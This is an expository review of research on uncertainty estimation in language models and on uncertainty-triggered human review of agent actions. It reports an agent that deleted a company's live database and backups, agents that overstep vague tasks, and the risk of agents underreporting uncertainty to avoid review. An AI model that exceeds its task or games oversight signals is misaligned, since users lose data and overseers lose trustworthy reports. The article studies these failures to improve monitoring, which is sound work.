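Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) estimates both kinds of uncertainty from a single answer. The method calculates how sensitive the answer's probability $p$ is to a small change in each of the model's weights. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient, $g$. If small changes to the weights would change the probability a lot, training may not have settled it.

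For small changes in the weights $\theta$,

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p]\approx g^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}[\theta]\,g\approx\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}[\theta]$, describes how uncertain the weights are after training. The second step assumes that all weights are equally uncertain and vary independently, so the covariance contributes only a constant factor. The epistemic score is then the squared length of the gradient, and the aleatoric score is $p(1-p)$.

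Without the covariance, the epistemic score may not reflect how much data the model has seen. Suppose a model has a separate weight for each of two coins, with $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and has seen ten tosses of one coin and a million of the other, half of them heads in both cases. Each gradient is $p(1-p)=0.25$, so both coins get an epistemic score of $0.25^2=0.0625$. Including the covariance would give a variance of about 0.025 for the first coin and 0.00000025 for the second.

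Grünefeld and colleagues defend the shortcut because estimating the covariance requires the original training data, which developers rarely publish, and substitute data can make the estimate worse. In a test on a small text classifier, scores that ignored the covariance had a rank correlation of 0.979 with scores based on all the data, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for scores based on data about only one group of topics. On artificial problems, their epistemic score had rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.99 with Bayesian calculations that require much more computation.

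The results for language models were mixed. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to have several plausible answers, combining the two scores gave the highest average of the methods compared, but only 0.63. On TriviaQA, the epistemic score fell to near chance. That is a poor sign because TriviaQA asks for facts, and an epistemic score should detect when a model doesn't know them.

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked the same scores and the entropy of each next token while models worked through mathematics and logic problems. Combined, the patterns over time predicted whether the final answer would be right with a score of up to 0.807. The epistemic signal alone was a slightly worse predictor than either aleatoric signal.

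### Wording, knowledge and random choice

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, replace the two-way split with three separate semantic entropies. For "input ambiguity", they ask five paraphrases of the question. For "knowledge gaps", they make five versions of the model by training small add-ons with different random starting points, and ask each version once. For "decoding randomness", they sample five answers from one model. They suggest a clarifying question for the first, a search for information for the second and a change to the sampling method for the third.

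The table shows how well each score predicted wrong answers to trivia questions and school mathematics problems.

| | Input | Knowledge | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trivia | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| Gemma 3 27B, mathematics | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

The knowledge score was no better than chance on trivia, where mistakes are most likely to come from missing knowledge. A plausible reason is that all five versions come from the same original model, so they share its gaps.

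The name "input ambiguity" is also misleading. Paraphrases keep the meaning of the question, so a paraphrase of the FM question still doesn't mention a country. Taparia and colleagues illustrate the score with the question of which Andrew Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the United States on 10 December 1993. It has one answer, yet its "input ambiguity" is 0.72. The model's answer depends on the wording, which suggests that the model hasn't learned the answer. A system that relied on the label would ask the user to clarify a clear question. Hou and colleagues' clarifications are better suited to detecting ambiguity because they change what the question means.

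### The same wrong answer every time

All of these methods depend on some sign that the model could have answered differently. When Taparia and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to name Walter Matthau's first film, it consistently answered "The Gangster" instead of the correct answer, "The Kentuckian". If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten were correct.

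Taking more samples wouldn't help, because it would only show more precisely how often the model gives an answer, not whether the answer is true. Ten identical answers are still compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a model that gives some other answer up to 26 percent of the time. A thousand would reduce that to 0.3 percent. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit of sampling and distinguish confabulations from consistent errors that a model has learned from its training data.

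Such errors are common in at least some models. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident mistakes that models make after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. More than 68 percent of these mistakes persisted when the researchers sampled ten more answers. Among answers with a probability of at least 95 percent, agreement between samples scored 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B at separating wrong answers from right ones. In Taparia and colleagues' trivia test, 17 percent of answers were wrong even where the input and decoding scores were both low.

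Most of the other methods don't help either. The model may give the same wrong answer to every clarified version of a question. Iterative prompting can't test the effect of "The Kentuckian" if the model never produces that answer. The gradient score shrinks as confidence rises, whether or not the model is right. In the coin example, it falls from 0.0625 at a probability of 50 percent to 0.0001 at 99 percent.

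Looking inside the model is more promising. *The Alignment Paradox* found that the entropy over all possible next tokens still contained some information when the top token had a probability of at least 95 percent. This entropy scored 0.686 for Mistral-7B and 0.732 for Qwen-8B. Probes might do better, but the main results of Ahdritz and colleagues cover only tokens about which the small model was visibly uncertain. If a larger model has learned the same mistake from similar data, training a probe on the larger model's confidence would not help the probe detect that mistake.

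The problem may matter more as models improve. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods and found that those based on agreement between samples did best overall. It also found that larger models got lower uncertainty scores. Larger models make fewer errors, so some of that drop is justified. But if arbitrary errors disappear faster than consistent ones, sampling will be unable to detect a growing share of those that remain.

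*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) concludes that measuring uncertainty can't fix errors that persist under every wording of the question. It suggests removing unreliable training data or checking answers against outside sources. But a system that checks only the answers that vary will never check the ones about Walter Matthau, so it also has to check some answers on which every sample agrees.

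## How well uncertainty triggers work for language-model agents

An agent that runs commands may act on its own mistake before anyone sees it, whereas a person reading a chatbot's wrong answer can catch the error before acting on it. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, describe an incident at the software company PocketOS, where an agent was working on a test system but had no instruction to stay within it. The agent reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups.

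They then measured how agents handle vague instructions by writing 69 kinds of maintenance task in 32 versions each, some of which left out which object to change or what to do with it. They gave these to five combinations of agent and model. In 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which the agents acted, the agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. The paper's abstract gives the same range for all runs. When instructions were vague, the agents mostly guessed, though they could have stopped to ask.

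### Matching the response to the doubt

Lin and colleagues start with ambiguity and missing knowledge, then add three sources of uncertainty that arise when agents work over many steps. The table applies their list to an agent that a user has told to delete "the old backup".

| Source of uncertainty | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Two backups fit the description | Ask the user |
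| Missing knowledge | The agent doesn't know whether it can undo the deletion | Look it up, or defer to someone who knows |
| Tools and environment | The list of files may be out of date | List the files again |
| Earlier steps | The agent may have misread the server's name | Go back and check |
| Other agents | Another agent says a second copy exists | Check for the copy directly |

The last three don't fit neatly into the aleatoric and epistemic categories. An unreliable list of files is noise at the current step, but the agent can reduce the noise by running the command again. A second agent's agreement may add little evidence, because agents with similar training can make the same mistake.

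*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses a simpler split. At every step, the agent rates its confidence in its next action and, separately, how much important detail the user's request leaves out. If the second rating passes a threshold, the agent asks the user to clarify. A request to "find me a shirt" should raise that rating because it gives no size or colour. If the request is precise but many shirts are similar, only the agent's confidence in its choice should fall.

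Matsnev's method separates an agent's doubt about the request from its doubt about the action. Matsnev tested it with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. Performance was measured by F1, which falls when an agent misses a needed question or asks an unnecessary one. On the household tasks, the method's average F1 was 73 percent higher than with a single confidence score, and 36 percent higher than with a version of that score that also kept a record of its earlier scores. The method does not estimate a posterior or decompose entropy. Its benefit comes from separating the two kinds of doubt, which is easier than separating chance from ignorance.

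An agent that is uncertain about an action may not need to defer to a person. *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents* has agents retry steps where their uncertainty is high, and reports that they complete more tasks. Retrying can help with errors that vary between attempts, but an agent that is confident in a wrong action won't retry it.

### Coding agents that ask

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested whether asking for clarification improves an agent's work. They used a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, in which the descriptions lacked important details. In their design, one agent edits the code while a second watches its progress for signs that the request is incomplete. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article on the study, gives these results for the model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

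| Set-up | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no questions allowed | 54.8% |
| Incomplete request, one agent that can ask | 61.2% |
| Incomplete request, second agent watching for gaps | 69.4% |
| Complete request | 70.4% |

The two-agent system asked questions on 344 of the 500 problems (68.8 percent) and solved 66 percent of those. The article's figures imply that the agent that couldn't ask solved about 44 percent of the same problems. On the other 156, the two-agent system solved 120 and the agent that couldn't ask solved 121. The two-agent system therefore seems to have limited its questions to problems where asking helped.

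Another model, Kimi K2.6, also solved 69.4 percent in the two-agent design, but it asked more than three times as many questions in total. A company that measured only the success rate would miss this extra demand on its users.

The first abstract credits the system with "well-calibrated uncertainty", while another version refers to "well-calibrated information-seeking behavior". The second description fits the evidence better, because asking at the right times doesn't show that an agent's stated probabilities are accurate.

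Later work is less encouraging. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods like this one, which leave the decision to ask to the model, often miss necessary questions. It also presents a competing method, which creates an incentive to stress this weakness. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tested nine leading models on software that clients had commissioned through the freelance site Upwork. Asking for clarification improved the results, but they were still worse than when the models were given complete requirements. One likely reason is that these agents were building new software, whereas an agent that repairs an existing program can learn a lot from the code about what the user wants.

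### A guard that can execute, ask or refuse

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a small separate model to check each action before the agent takes it, so the agent doesn't have to judge its own uncertainty. This guard allows the action, sends it to the user for confirmation, or refuses it. Guards that only label actions safe or unsafe have no good label for an action that is harmless in itself but may not be what the user wants.

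The training examples came from existing safety tests and from agents working in real business software, such as systems for health records, passwords and team chat. Two language models labelled each action, and the researchers settled the models' disagreements and checked the whole test set. Some examples included a note about the user, so the same action could need confirmation from a cautious user but not from one who had already approved such work.

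For actions it doesn't refuse, the guard compares the probabilities $p_E$ and $p_A$ that it gives to "execute" and "ask". It lets the action go ahead if

$$\frac{p_E}{p_E+p_A}\ge\tau.$$

Raising the threshold $\tau$ produces more questions. The guard refuses whenever "refuse" is the most probable of the three options, regardless of $\tau$, so an operator who lowers $\tau$ to reduce interruptions can't accidentally switch off refusals.

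| | Correct decisions | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | 52.0% | 23.0% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Safety Sentry, unfamiliar email service | 85.4% | 16.5% | 7.7% |

The comparison favours Safety Sentry because only it was trained on examples labelled by these rules. Chen and colleagues also used the test set to choose the threshold for the headline result, although a threshold chosen on separate data gave similar results. The drop on the email service, which the guard had never seen in training, is probably a better guide to what a new customer should expect.

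The guard's results would also look worse in everyday use than in the test, because the agent needed to ask the user about 34 percent of the test actions. Suppose it needs to ask about only 2 percent of everyday actions and the rest are safe to execute. In every 1,000 actions, at the headline error rates, the guard would stop about 19 of the 20 questionable ones and interrupt the user needlessly about 49 times. At the error rates for the email service, it would stop 18 and interrupt needlessly about 162 times.

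### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated task

Most of these triggers judge one step at a time, but users care whether the whole task succeeds. Lin and colleagues use a coin example to prove that accurate confidence in each step doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the task. Suppose a task has two steps, both of which must succeed, and one toss of a fair coin decides both outcomes. The agent gives each step a 50 percent chance, which is calibrated because each succeeds half the time. Multiplying the two gives the task a 25 percent chance, but the task actually succeeds half the time because the steps always succeed or fail together.

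If both steps of a task succeed when a coin lands heads and fail when it lands tails, the task succeeds 50 percent of the time. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the task never succeeds. The agent's 50 percent confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so the agent can't tell from that confidence which case it is in.

For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the missing information is the correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes:

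$$P(\text{both succeed})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With the coin, this is $0.25+0.25\rho$, which gives 0.5 when $\rho=1$ and 0 when $\rho=-1$.

Longer tasks leave even more room for error. Suppose a task requires 20 steps, and each succeeds 95 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the task succeeds 36 percent of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, it succeeds 95 percent of the time. If exactly one randomly chosen step fails in each run, the task never succeeds.

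The proof assumes that one failed step ruins the task, which isn't true of an agent that can retry. A designer could instead count a step as successful only if the task can still succeed afterwards. Multiplying the steps' probabilities of success then works, provided each probability takes the earlier successes into account, but nobody can observe this kind of success while the agent is running.

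Lin and colleagues found this dependence when Qwen3.5-9B did simulated household tasks. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49 percent of runs would complete them without a wrong step, but 62 percent did. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14 percent and the actual figure was 27 percent.

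### Stated confidence against a step counter

Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can detect when a task is going badly by asking four models at every step how likely they were to eventually succeed. They compared these estimates with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Two models answered questions that required searching several documents, with a limit of six steps. The other two did household tasks in a simulator, with a limit of 50.

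The table shows how well each signal ranked successful runs above failed ones (0.5 is no better than guessing). The last column shows how far stated confidence exceeded the actual success rate late in the runs.

| Model and task | Stated confidence | Step count | Late overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 0.591 | 0.562 | 29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | Above the step count | 0.495 | 61 points |
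| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 0.533 | 0.755 | 42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 0.293 | 0.768 | 83 points |

Stated confidence was clearly better than the step count only for Gemini. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference was too small to rely on. The step count was much better on the household tasks, because successful runs finished early and failing ones continued towards the limit. Llama's confidence was misleading, since it tended to be higher in runs that failed.

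All four models were overconfident late in their runs, although the Gemini figure is based on only 13 late readings. Both Qwen models were underconfident early, so averaging over the whole run understated their late overconfidence.

Recalibrating the forecasts afterwards doesn't solve the problem. When Lin and colleagues adjusted Llama's forecasts to match its actual success rate, the calibration error almost vanished, but only because nearly all the adjusted forecasts were about 11 percent. They were correct on average but couldn't be used to predict which runs would fail, so no threshold would have turned them into a useful trigger.

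The agents in the household runs were also confident when they went wrong. On average, Qwen took its first wrong step about a third of the way through a run, and Llama about a fifth. Both models rated their confidence in that step at about 85 percent. The agent later recovered in roughly six out of ten of these runs, but no more than one in ten succeeded, because by then the agents had used up too many of their steps. A person who stepped in only when the run was visibly failing would usually have been too late.

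This is also why the step counter is a poor trigger, even though it predicts failure well. It becomes informative only after the agent has taken many steps, and it can't show what went wrong or whether a person could fix it.

The evidence for long tasks comes from two small models in one simulator, and Gemini was tested on no more than six steps. Larger models may judge long tasks better, but Gemini's overconfidence on short tasks gives no reason to assume that they do. A company would have to test its own agent on its own tasks.

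### Training affects what a model admits

Whether an agent says it doesn't know depends on its training as well as its knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by saying it doesn't know, so developers who aim for high scores will end up with models that guess. A trigger that fires only when such a model says it doesn't know would miss many of its mistakes.

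They suggest deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the minimum confidence at which it should answer. If that minimum is 90 percent and a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer should lose nine. A guess that is 90 percent likely to be right then earns $0.9-0.1\times9=0$ points on average, the same as admitting ignorance, and a less confident guess loses points on average.

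Training can also make models more likely to express uncertainty. Lin and colleagues describe a method called R-tuning, which first identifies the training questions a model already answers correctly. It then trains the model to add an expression of certainty to those answers and an expression of doubt to the rest. Another method rewards an agent for stopping when the run would otherwise have failed, and penalises it for stopping when the run would have succeeded.

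In *VeriOS*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained phone and computer agents to ask about missing information, sensitive actions and other problems on the screen. The trained agent recognised the type of situation 80 percent of the time, compared with 47 to 61 percent for existing models. When information was missing, their best agent took the right step in 73 percent of cases, compared with at most 21 percent for existing models.

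An agent gains little from asking a question if it can't use the answer. When Wu and colleagues added correct questions and answers to the prompts of untrained models, some of the models got worse at ordinary steps. One small model's success rate fell from 38 to 30 percent.

Lin and colleagues warn that an agent trained on uncertainty scores may learn to report less uncertainty without fixing whatever caused it. If a company rewards its agent for finishing tasks with few interruptions, and the agent's own score decides when to interrupt for review, the agent can increase its reward by reporting less uncertainty. The safest remedy is probably to keep the score that triggers a review out of the reward.

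### A thousand actions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and a trigger flags the 100 in which the agent is least confident. If reviewers catch 12 of the harmful actions among those 100, the other 8 go uncaught.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 892 | 900 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Reviewing 100 actions at random would catch two harmful ones on average. Using this trigger to choose which 100 to review catches six times as many, but still misses 40 percent of the harmful actions.

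The obvious response is to raise the confidence an action needs to avoid review, so that people review more actions. Whether this works depends on why the trigger missed the other eight. If the agent was only slightly too confident in them, a small change will catch them. But if it was as confident in them as in its ordinary work, they are scattered among the 900 unflagged actions, and people will have to review about 112 more actions for each one they find, compared with about eight for each of the first 12. Catching four of the remaining eight would then take about 450 more reviews, for a total of 550.

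The problem is even worse if the agent is more confident when it is wrong, as Llama was in the household runs, because changing the threshold will then catch the missed actions only after most others.

Reviewing more actions can also make each review less careful. If reviewers who face 550 actions overlook a third of the 16 harmful ones, they will catch about 11, fewer than the 12 they caught when they had only 100 actions to review.

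Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of permission requests. A high approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether users have stopped paying attention, though people often take it as a sign that they have. In the example, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 88 of the 100 flagged actions.

### What should accompany the trigger

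If a review costs \$5, each of the first 12 catches costs about \$42 and each later one about \$560. It is worth paying \$560 to prevent the loss of a customer database but not to prevent a badly named file. The threshold should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the setting that best balanced the guard's two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

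Designers shouldn't rely on agents to judge the stakes. Ji and colleagues gave agents the same tasks, described as taking place either on a contained system or on a shared one where mistakes would spread and be permanent. The agents were barely less willing to act in the more dangerous setting.

Designers can judge an action's reversibility in advance more easily than its chance of error. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. A company can require approval for every permanent deletion or payment, however confident the agent is. Suppose 50 of the 900 unflagged actions are irreversible and include five of the eight harmful ones. Reviewing all 50 takes ten reviews per harmful action caught, compared with about 112 when people search all 900. Approval has to come before the action because the action can't be undone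 afterwards.

A rule of this kind will miss harm that builds up through reversible steps, and it can't cover actions that nobody thought to list. Novelty checks help with the second problem. Wu and colleagues mention GEM, a system that calls a person when an input looks unlike its training data. A simpler check could search the company's logs and require approval the first time an agent uses a particular command on a particular system. This check doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it can catch a confident mistake. But it will also interrupt a lot of harmless new work, and it will miss a familiar command that is wrong this time.

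Random audits are the only one of these measures that shows how much the others miss. If the company never looks at unflagged actions, it sees the 12 harmful actions that the trigger caught but may never learn of the eight it missed. Suppose it reviews a random tenth of the unflagged actions, or 90 in each batch of 1,000 actions. In a single batch, it has about a 57 percent chance of finding at least one of the eight. Over ten batches, it can expect to find about eight, which would suggest that the trigger had missed about 80. The true number could plausibly be from 35 to 160, but even a rough estimate would show that the trigger was missing a large share of the harm. The company should choose the audited actions by a method that the agent can't predict or influence.
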